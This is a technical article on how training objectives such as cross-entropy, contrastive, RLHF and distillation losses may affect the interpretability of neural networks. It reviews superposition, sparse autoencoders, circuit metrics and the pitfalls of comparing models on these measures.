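# Does the training objective make a model's internals easier or harder to interpret?

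## Training objectives and the parts of a model that researchers try to read

A neural network computes its outputs from a large set of numerical weights. Training adjusts those weights to lower or raise a quantity called the training objective, which is usually prediction error but sometimes reward. Interpretability researchers try to work out from the numbers inside a trained network how it arrives at its outputs. Developers choose objectives mainly for performance, but the choice may also affect how well anyone can later understand the network.

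Two vision transformers of the same size (ViT-B/16) differ in their training objective. Both cut a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and process them together, but one learned to assign labels that people had supplied, while the other, DINOv3, learned from pictures without labels. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) extracted features from both networks, showed people pictures on which a given feature was active, and asked them to click where it would be active on a new picture. People did better than chance on both networks, with a median score of 86 for the label-trained one and 79.6 for DINOv3, on a scale where 50 is chance. But the two networks also learned from different pictures, and Colin and colleagues list training data among the factors that may affect interpretability.

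### What training minimises or maximises

The label-trained network uses supervised learning with a cross-entropy loss. For an input x with correct label y, the loss is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.99.

Self-supervised learning takes its training targets from the data itself. Language models mostly learn by next-token prediction, in which the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. The loss is again cross-entropy, −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), but the labels now come from the text, and every position in every document supplies one. A language model at the end of this stage is called a base model. In masked prediction, the model predicts hidden tokens or image patches from the visible ones on all sides. For image patches, the loss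 may be the squared error of the pixel values instead of cross-entropy.

Contrastive learning works on pairs, such as two crops of one photograph or, in the model CLIP, a picture and its caption. The loss is low when the representations of a matching pair lie close together and those of mismatched pairs lie far apart:

L = −log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(a, bⱼ)/τ) ]

Here a and b are the matching pair, and s is the similarity between two vectors, usually the cosine of the angle between them. The sum runs over b and the mismatched items in the same batch, and τ sets how much weight the loss gives to mismatched items that are similar to a. The loss doesn't set a target for any individual coordinate of the representation.

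Chat models go through further stages after the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the next-token loss to example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the predicted score of answer y to prompt x. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities π have moved from those of its starting point π₀, and β sets the price of moving.

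RL with verifiable rewards replaces the learned score with an automatic check that gives 1 if the final answer to a math problem is correct or a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The check usually covers only the outcome, so any chain of reasoning that ends in the right answer earns the same reward.

Distillation trains a student model to match the outputs of a teacher model. A common loss is KL(T ‖ S), where T and S are the output probabilities of the teacher and student, so the student's target at each position is a whole distribution rather than one correct token. Developers also use the word for fine-tuning a student on text generated by the teacher, which uses the same loss as SFT. The DINO models use a form of distillation in which the network learns to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself on other views of the same image.

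### Neurons, features and circuits

An activation is the value that a neuron or a layer takes on a given input. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional space. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for an axis of that space that the architecture makes special. Typically a nonlinear function does this, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero on each coordinate separately. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, has no such function. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that one can rotate the residual stream's space without changing the computation. There is therefore little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

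A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "written in French" or "shows a dog's snout". Most methods assume that feature i has a direction wᵢ in activation space and that the layer's activation h is roughly a weighted sum, h ≈ Σ fᵢwᵢ, where fᵢ is the strength of the feature on that input. Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature, and Elhage and colleagues considered three without committing to any. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict the presence of a concept and to have a causal effect on behaviour related to it. Not all features are single directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe work in which language models arrange days and months in circles, which take up two dimensions each.

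Researchers use a linear probe to test for a property they can name in advance. They freeze the model, collect its activations on labelled inputs, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of properties. It is a second network that rewrites an activation h as a few active entries from a large dictionary. An encoder computes z = ReLU(Uh + b), most of whose entries should be zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Dz + c. Training minimises

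‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

in which the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries. Each column of D is then a candidate feature direction. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. An SAE has a training objective too, and what it finds in a model depends partly on that.

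A circuit is the part of a network that is enough to carry out a particular behaviour. For example, given "Alice and Bob went to the shop, and Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". To find the circuit, researchers switch components off, or swap in activations from a sentence with a different name, and keep the smallest set of components that still produces the answer. These components may be whole layers, attention heads (which move information between positions in the text), neurons or SAE features.

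### Why one neuron responds to several things

Researchers need much of this apparatus because many neurons do not stand for a single feature. Bricken and colleagues, for example, show a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic.

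One hypothesis for the polysemanticity observed in neurons is superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A plane can hold only two perpendicular directions, so five features in a plane must have directions that overlap, and reading one feature picks up some of the others. This causes little error if the features are rarely active together, and Elhage and colleagues built small artificial networks in which the overlap appears as features become rarer. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition that requires the feature directions to overlap and a single decoder to still be able to recover the value of each feature to within a stated error.

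Their survey also gives a simple example of polysemanticity without superposition. Two features start on two neurons, one each. Rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, so the neurons are polysemantic. There is still no superposition, because the feature directions remain perpendicular. No information is lost, and rotating back restores one feature per neuron.

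There are other routes to the same observation:

- Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes put two features on one neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity then kept them there.
- Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list the hypothesis that training noise such as dropout, which switches neurons off at random, leads a network to store features redundantly across several neurons.
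- Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That rules out superposition, but neurons still mixed features, and they trace this to the cross-entropy loss.
- The observer may lack the concept. Barez and colleagues note that a network can have coherent units of information for which people have no word, and a neuron that tracks one of these may look like a jumble.

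Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much superposition, rotation and noise each contribute to polysemanticity in a real trained model. So if neurons are less polysemantic under one loss than another, the comparison alone can't show whether the cause is less superposition, a different rotation or less noise.

### Four properties that can come apart

"Easier to interpret" can mean several things, and four of them recur in the experiments. Feature sparsity is how few features are active on a typical input. Polysemanticity is how many unrelated features a single neuron responds to. Readability by probes is how accurately a linear classifier can recover a property from the activations. Circuit size is how many parts of the model are needed to reproduce a behaviour. A model can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others.

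A linear probe recovers both features perfectly from the rotated pair of neurons above, even though neither neuron has a clear meaning. A training objective that doesn't determine the orientation of a model's representations could therefore produce highly polysemantic neurons but still allow very accurate linear probes.

The reverse can happen when features are sparse. Shi and colleagues analyze two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, which share one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. The positive part of h estimates f₁, and the positive part of −h estimates f₂. These estimates fail only when both features are active, and they explain a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout explains exactly half for any p. So the information can be present even when a linear probe's score is mediocre.

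A probe can score well on a property that the network doesn't use. Linear probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights. Shi and colleagues also cite experiments on single neurons that detect French text. Removing one raised the loss by 8% in a model of 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model of 6.9 billion. Researchers have to intervene on a feature to learn whether it matters to the computation, as they do when they search for circuits.

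Circuit size in turn depends on the units used to measure it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) changed a model's answer on the Alice-and-Bob task by swapping in activations from a sentence with a different name. They had to swap fewer SAE features than principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to get equally close to the target output.

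Measures with similar names can rank models differently. When people guessed where features would be active, contrastive CLIP scored 79.7 and the label-free DINOv2 scored 71. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite order for a different kind of localisation, based on whether the features active at an image patch match its content.

### What else changes when the objective changes

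Developers rarely change the objective alone, and at least five other factors can affect the same measurements.

Data is perhaps the hardest factor to separate from the training objective. Training without labels can use unlabelled pictures, so it tends to use many more pictures, and different kinds, than training with labels. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so changing the reward also changes the training text. Data can matter even when the loss stays fixed. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in artificial networks just by making the features rarer.

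Differences in model size can affect scores nearly as much as differences in training objective. Colin and colleagues also tested a smaller label-trained network, ViT-S/16, which scored 80.3 against 86 for ViT-B/16. The 5.7-point gap between these two supervised models is close to the 6.4-point gap between ViT-B/16 and DINOv3. Comparing a distilled model with its teacher usually raises the same problem, because the student tends to be smaller.

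Architecture determines which layers have neurons with special axes. Small details matter too. For example, DINOv2 uses 14-pixel patches, while the other models in the human study use 16-pixel patches, so it divides the same picture into 256 patches instead of 196.

The optimiser is the rule that turns the loss into changes to the weights. Adam, a common choice, scales the change to each weight separately, so it can treat the coordinate axes as special even where the loss and the architecture do not. Regularisation adds penalties or noise to training to prevent overfitting. Work on dropout and sparsity penalties suggests that regularisation can produce polysemantic neurons independently of the main loss.

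The best evidence about objectives would come from training the same architecture on the same data, with the same optimiser and regularisation, and changing only the loss. This is feasible for objectives that use labels or image patches, but harder for reinforcement learning, because the model's own answers are part of the training data and change as it learns. A partial remedy is to record the answers produced during reinforcement learning and train a second copy of the starting model on them with cross-entropy, so that both copies learn from the same text.

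## How interpretability is measured, and what spoils comparisons between models

Even if two networks differ only in the loss function used to train them, every common measure of interpretability can favour one for reasons unrelated to how well people could understand it.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early tool for comparing image networks. The tool relies on Broden, a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. The extended paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports 1,197 concepts, each corresponding to an English word.

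The method separately tests each channel, which is one of the activation maps that a convolutional layer produces. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes the steps. Researchers run every Broden picture through the network and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed. The places above the threshold form a mask, which they stretch to the size of the picture and compare with the pixels labelled for each concept. They measure the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. A channel with an IoU above 0.04 counts as a detector for that concept, and a network's score is its number of detectors.

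That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. Colin and colleagues also object that the method can find only concepts that Broden contains, and only where a single channel represents them. Rotating a network's representations can therefore lower its score without destroying any information. Networks trained on object labels may have an advantage, because many of Broden's concepts are also object names.

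### Asking people to choose between two pictures

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested directly how well people understand what activates a unit. In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures activates it more. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%. The experiment covered 84 randomly chosen units in each of nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses.

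The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million pictures to 400 million. Neither more parameters nor more training data made units easier to interpret. Every model scored about 80% when the examples were natural pictures, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. The newer ConvNeXt and ViT did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Even the 80% is inflated, because the two new pictures came from the extremes of each unit's range, and accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme ones.

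Two pairs of models in the experiment differ in training objective. One pair is ResNet-50s and the other is ViT-Bs, and in each pair one model was trained on labels and the other with CLIP's contrastive loss. But the CLIP models were also trained on CLIP's 400 million pictures, so any difference in interpretability could come from the loss or the data.

Another problem with the task is that people can solve it by elimination. If the weakly activating examples all show corn, the new picture with corn in it is probably the wrong answer, whatever the unit responds to. To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of each unit's range (rank 25,000 out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about what the unit detects. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% on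 ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials).

The published scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting each model's baseline leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 to 27 for ViT-B/32 (the published scores are rounded), which reverses the ranking.

I would not lean on the reversal itself, though, since it depends on the form of the correction.

The usual correction for guessing also divides by the difference between a perfect score and the baseline. That gives (83 − 60.0)/(100 − 60.0) = 57.5% for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6) = 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. The control experiment is good evidence that the original three-point gap means little, but weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable. Colin and colleagues ran it on only two of the nine models, so the finding about scale is still based on uncorrected scores.

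Their own click test shows only one picture, so there is no second picture to reject. It scores a click by ranking the activation at the clicked spot against the rest of the picture. A spot with the feature's mean activation scores 0.5, so features with broad and narrow activations have the same chance level. The activations come from a heatmap, which is an estimate, but computing the heatmaps a second way left the models in broadly the same order.

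### Asking a language model to describe a feature

Human studies are too slow for dictionaries with 100,000 features, so researchers often use a language model instead. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini read the texts that most activated a neuron and wrote a description. Using only the description, it then judged which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron, when half of them did. The score of the model being interpreted is the average accuracy over 100 of its neurons. Chance is 0.5, and a small ordinary transformer scored 0.565.

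*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly used another version of the task, "fuzzing", in which the judge sees texts with some words marked and decides whether the marked words activate the feature. In "simulation", a more expensive version, the judge predicts the activations, and the score is their correlation with the real ones.

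The choice of test texts matters a great deal for rare features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text will probably mention neither, so it won't test a description that mentions only Socrates. Balanced samples, such as the 10 active and 10 silent texts, avoid this problem.

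Averaging interpretability scores over features can also overstate how much of a model's activity the descriptions explain, because a plain average gives the features that contribute most no more weight than features that hardly ever fire. In the hundreds of SAEs that Zhang and Wang evaluated, the ten features that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some dictionaries. The features that contributed most were less interpretable and more redundant than the others.

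### The SAE as a source of error

Many recent comparisons score SAE features instead of neurons, so their results depend partly on the quality of the SAE. The simplest quality measure is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. It is a poor guide to whether the SAE has found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them frequent ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

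Other measures test how useful the features are. Sparse probing checks whether a few SAE features are enough to predict a labelled property. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features most tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran such tests five times on one fixed SAE. Scores varied by 0.2% of their mean for one version of sparse probing, and by 23% for targeted probe perturbation with 50 features deleted. With 500 deleted, the perturbation score fell as the SAE trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

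The features an SAE learns also depend on the random numbers that start its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this random seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other and counted it as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the counterpart's. By that standard, two SAEs with 32,000 features on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many of the unshared features still had good descriptions, so a convincing description does not show that a second SAE would find the same feature.

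Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more encouraging results. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature from one SAE reappeared in another about 75% of the time. Most features came back either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable features did little harm to reconstruction or next-token prediction. These features differed individually from seed to seed, but together they spanned much the same part of activation space, so different SAEs seem to divide up a shared region in different ways.

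The gap between 30% and 75% partly reflects the SAE's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, though reconstruction was already close at the smaller data sizes. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) made features more stable by forcing the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal one.

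Suppose researchers fit one SAE to a label-trained network and another to a contrastive one, and find that most features differ. Two SAEs fit to the same network might have differed just as much. To tell whether the difference comes from the networks or from the SAEs, the researchers need to fit several SAEs to each network.

### What an untrained network can score

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They had not corrected for the large number of statistical tests they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from neural networks, in which probes, SAEs and circuit searches produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

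Heap and colleagues ran the most direct test for SAEs. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the original and random versions, and scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the random networks scored lower in the 70-million-parameter model. When the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of word embeddings, scores fell to near chance, so the scoring method can detect an absence of structure.

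The structure may come from the text. Suppose the input is a mixture x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which keeps the same sparse entries but changes their directions. An SAE can therefore find those entries even in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues found, however, that features in random networks tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

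Randomising the SAE instead of the network raises a similar concern. Korznikov and colleagues held parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. These SAEs still scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72. Small differences between training objectives on these measures would therefore be hard to trust.

Some tests do pass the check. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which SAEs with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones at controlling a model's answers on the Alice-and-Bob task. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in raw model dimensions. With random weights, none of 175 candidates passed its threshold in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in Mistral 7B. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared several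 measures on CLIP and found that some separated trained SAEs from untrained ones, while another scored the untrained SAE higher. Each measure therefore needs its own control, because one measure's result may not hold for another.

### When a shared word looks like a mixed neuron

Ambiguous words can inflate measures of polysemanticity in language models. A neuron that fires for "river bank" and "savings bank" appears to mix two concepts, but it may only be responding to the word "bank". To separate these possibilities, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used 407 ambiguous words to compare activations for the same word with different meanings and for different words with the same meaning. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations overlapped more when the word was shared than when the meaning was shared.

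Standard scores flagged some neurons as polysemantic, but about 57% of the input pairs that activated them shared a word form. That figure applies only to a set of ambiguous words. SAEs had the same problem, as 18–36% of the features active on these words did not distinguish their senses. One GPT-2 feature was automatically labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it fired on 47.5% of inputs and responded alike to the different senses of 232 words.

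Ait Hou and Hwa's correction removes the polysemantic label from only 6.5–10.4% of the flagged GPT-2 neurons. They call this a conservative lower bound, but the correction leaves most of the measured polysemanticity in place. Word form could still distort a comparison of objectives, because its influence declined faster with depth in BERT and ELECTRA, which see the words on both sides, than in models trained on next-token prediction. An uncorrected score could therefore make the later layers of a next-token model look more polysemantic than they are.

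### Circuit size depends on the required accuracy

A small circuit is useful only if it reproduces the behaviour. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) gives three standard criteria: a circuit should perform the task as well as the full model (faithfulness), contain every part that the model uses for it (completeness), and be as small as possible (minimality). Researchers usually rank the connections between components by importance, keep the top k, and measure

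F(k) = [Y(k) − Y(corrupt)] / [Y(clean) − Y(corrupt)]

Y measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. Y(clean) is its value on the normal input, and Y(corrupt) is its value on an altered input, such as one with the names swapped. Y(k) is its value when only the top k connections carry the normal activations. Circuit size is the smallest k at which F reaches a chosen level.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, shows how much the chosen level matters. Starting from GPT-2 Small, Elimadi continued training one copy on ordinary next-token prediction and another with an adversarial loss, which also penalises errors when small, deliberately harmful changes are made to the word embeddings. The connections needed for the Alice-and-Bob task, out of 32,491, were:

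| Faithfulness | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Reporting only the 70% level would favour ordinary training, while reporting only the 95% level would favour adversarial training by a factor of eight. Elimadi does not count anything below 85% as a circuit. The ties may also hide differences, because the search tried only certain values of k.

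*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly minor changes in how researchers switch off components can greatly alter a circuit's faithfulness score. A model can also have more than one circuit for the same task, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuit non-uniqueness. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), 12 searches of GPT-2 Small with different seeds and the same target size produced circuits of similar faithfulness, but pairs of them shared only 50–70% of their combined connections (an IoU of 0.5–0.7). Comparing models by circuit size may therefore be more stable than comparing them by which parts their circuits contain.

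### What a fair comparison would need

Elimadi's experiment comes close in several ways. Both copies had the same architecture and starting weights, saw the same billion tokens in the same order, and used the same optimiser for the same number of steps. They were also about equally accurate on the task (99.6% and 99.4%), which matters because a model that performs a task badly may use fewer features for it. On a second task, comparing years, the adversarial model was weaker, and Elimadi did not treat its lower feature count as independent evidence of simplicity.

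However, the design has only one ordinary model per text collection, and repeated training runs can differ a good deal. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times with different seeds and recorded which SAE features were active together. On a scale where 0 means identical, the fine-tuned models differed from the base model by 0.057–0.061, but they still differed from one another by 0.034–0.038.

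Their analysis also shows how many runs a comparison needs. If the objective made no difference, the probability that all n runs with either objective would score higher than all n runs with the other is 2(n!)²/(2n)!. This is 33% for two runs each, 10% for three and 2.9% for four. Four runs per objective are feasible for fine-tuning or small networks, but very expensive for pretraining a large one. Each trained model also needs several SAEs if the measure depends on them.

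Each model needs its own control experiment to establish the chance level, because the nominal 50% was wrong by different amounts for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. Heap and colleagues found that a trained model resembled random networks with weights scaled to match its own more closely than it resembled its own initial weights, so a control that uses only the initial weights can overstate the effect of training. For fine-tuning, the base model is a more informative control than an untrained network. Chen and colleagues found that the top 1% of active features in their base model's graph already received 42.7% of the incoming weight. A study of the reinforcement-learned model alone could have attributed this concentration to reinforcement learning.

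## How a loss function leads neurons to mix several features

A neuron may mix features because mixing lowers the loss, or it may mix them by chance because the loss is the same either way. If mixing lowers the loss, changing the objective should change how much mixing occurs. If mixing happens by chance, the network's width and regularisation should matter more.

### Two features in one dimension

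To study how a loss can favour mixing, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress an input and then rebuild it. The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is usually absent (zero) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and reconstructs it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

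Column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i in the hidden space. The bias b allows the network to output the average value of a feature it doesn't store. The loss, averaged over inputs, is

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i adds to the loss. Elhage and colleagues chose the importances by hand. In a real network they follow from the training objective. For example, a detector of floppy ears matters a great deal to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

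Without the ReLU, the loss is roughly the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first term falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. In this linear network, overlap never lowers the total loss, so the best solution stores the m most important features and ignores the rest, however rare the features are.

The ReLU changes the balance by removing interference between two features that point in opposite directions, unless both are active, as in the earlier example of two features sharing one dimension. If each feature is active on a share p of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on a share p². Making features ten times rarer therefore cuts the benefit of storing one by a factor of about ten, but cuts the harm from overlap by a factor of a hundred.

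The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. The model can store x₁ exactly, with W = (1, 0), and always output the mean, p/2, for x₂. The loss is then the variance of x₂, p/3 − p²/4.

The other option is to store both features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. The hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). An input of (0.9, 0) comes back unchanged, but (0.9, 0.4) comes back as (0.5, 0). When both features are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers is 1/6, so the average loss is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

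Of these two solutions, storing both has the lower loss when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, its loss is about 0.003, compared with 0.031 for storing one.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without a bias exactly. When features are common and both matter, the best weights can be close to (1/√2, 1/√2), so that both outputs equal the average (x₁ + x₂)/2. For equally important features, the squared error is then p/3 − p²/4, the same as when the model stores one feature and guesses the mean of the other, so minimizing it doesn't favor a dimension with one clear meaning over one that blends two.

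Larger networks show the same trade-off. A network with two dimensions for five features of unequal importance stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three when it was trained on features that are always active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) have since proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss for a family of such networks, which are tight when features are very rare.

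The hidden layer in these networks has no activation function, so its axes aren't neurons in the strict sense. So Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. When features were active on 30% of inputs, each neuron represented a single feature. At 3%, a few neurons mixed many of the less important features, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic.

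### Changing only the importance

Now let errors on x₂ count r times as much as errors on x₁. Dropping x₂ costs r(p/3 − p²/4), while storing both costs (1 + r)p²/6. Dropping x₂ is cheaper when

r < 2p / (4 − 5p)

At p = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.057. By symmetry, once r exceeds 17.5, giving the dimension to x₂ and dropping x₁ yields a lower loss than mixing. Between those values, mixing the two features has the lowest loss of the three solutions. At p = 0.01 the mixed range is far wider, from about 0.005 to 198.

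The inputs and the architecture are the same throughout. The objective sets how much each feature matters, which determines whether the network stores that feature separately, mixes it with another or drops it.

The boundaries are less sharp in practice than in this comparison. McGrath found that, as features become rarer, the best weights can move smoothly from storing one feature to storing both. Training also does not always reach the best weights, so Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of rarity and importance and discarded the one with the highest loss before averaging.

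Correlations between features also matter. Features that never occur together tended to end up in opposite directions, since their overlap does no harm. This may partly explain why the meanings that share a neuron often seem unrelated, as with the neuron for Korean text and HTTP requests. Features that always occur together tended to get separate dimensions if there was room. If there wasn't, the network sometimes merged a pair into one direction that tracked their sum.

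### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, extend this reasoning to many features by treating the hidden dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

which is the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. It is 1 for a feature that overlaps with nothing, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair of equal length, and 0 for a feature that the network ignores. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

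When two features share dimensions, a little more capacity may reduce the loss more for one than for the other. Moving capacity to that feature then lowers the loss. At the optimum, no such move helps, so all features that share dimensions have the same marginal loss reduction, λ. A feature gets a dimension to itself if its marginal loss reduction is still above λ at full capacity, and it gets no capacity if its marginal loss reduction is below λ even at zero capacity.

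Sharing also depends on diminishing returns. If each additional unit of capacity reduced the loss more than the last, the best allocation would give each feature either full capacity or none. In the networks that Scherlis and colleagues studied, returns diminish when features are rare and increase when they are common.

They solved one network exactly. Its target is Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and its neurons square their inputs. The expected squared error is

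(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The features have mean zero and variance one, and k is their kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴. The first term measures errors on real features, and the second measures false interactions that overlap creates. Rarer features have a higher k, which makes the false interactions relatively cheap. For a feature spread evenly around zero when active, k = 9/(5p), or 18 at p = 0.1. Features share dimensions only when k is above 3, and then only if their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ. Within that range,

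C = [(k − 1)v/λ − 2] / (k − 3)

Here is what the formula gives for four features in two dimensions with k = 18, under two sets of importances:

| Feature | Importance, narrow objective | Capacity | Importance, broad objective | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.02 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.43 |

The features are equally rare in both cases. Under the narrow objective, A has its own dimension, B and C share the other, and the network does not represent D. Under the broad objective, the network represents all four features, and none has its own dimension.

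Even a very important feature doesn't always get a neuron to itself, though. When Scherlis and colleagues put six features into three dimensions in the network of Elhage and colleagues, a feature could remain mixed even if it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This didn't happen in Scherlis and colleagues' own network.

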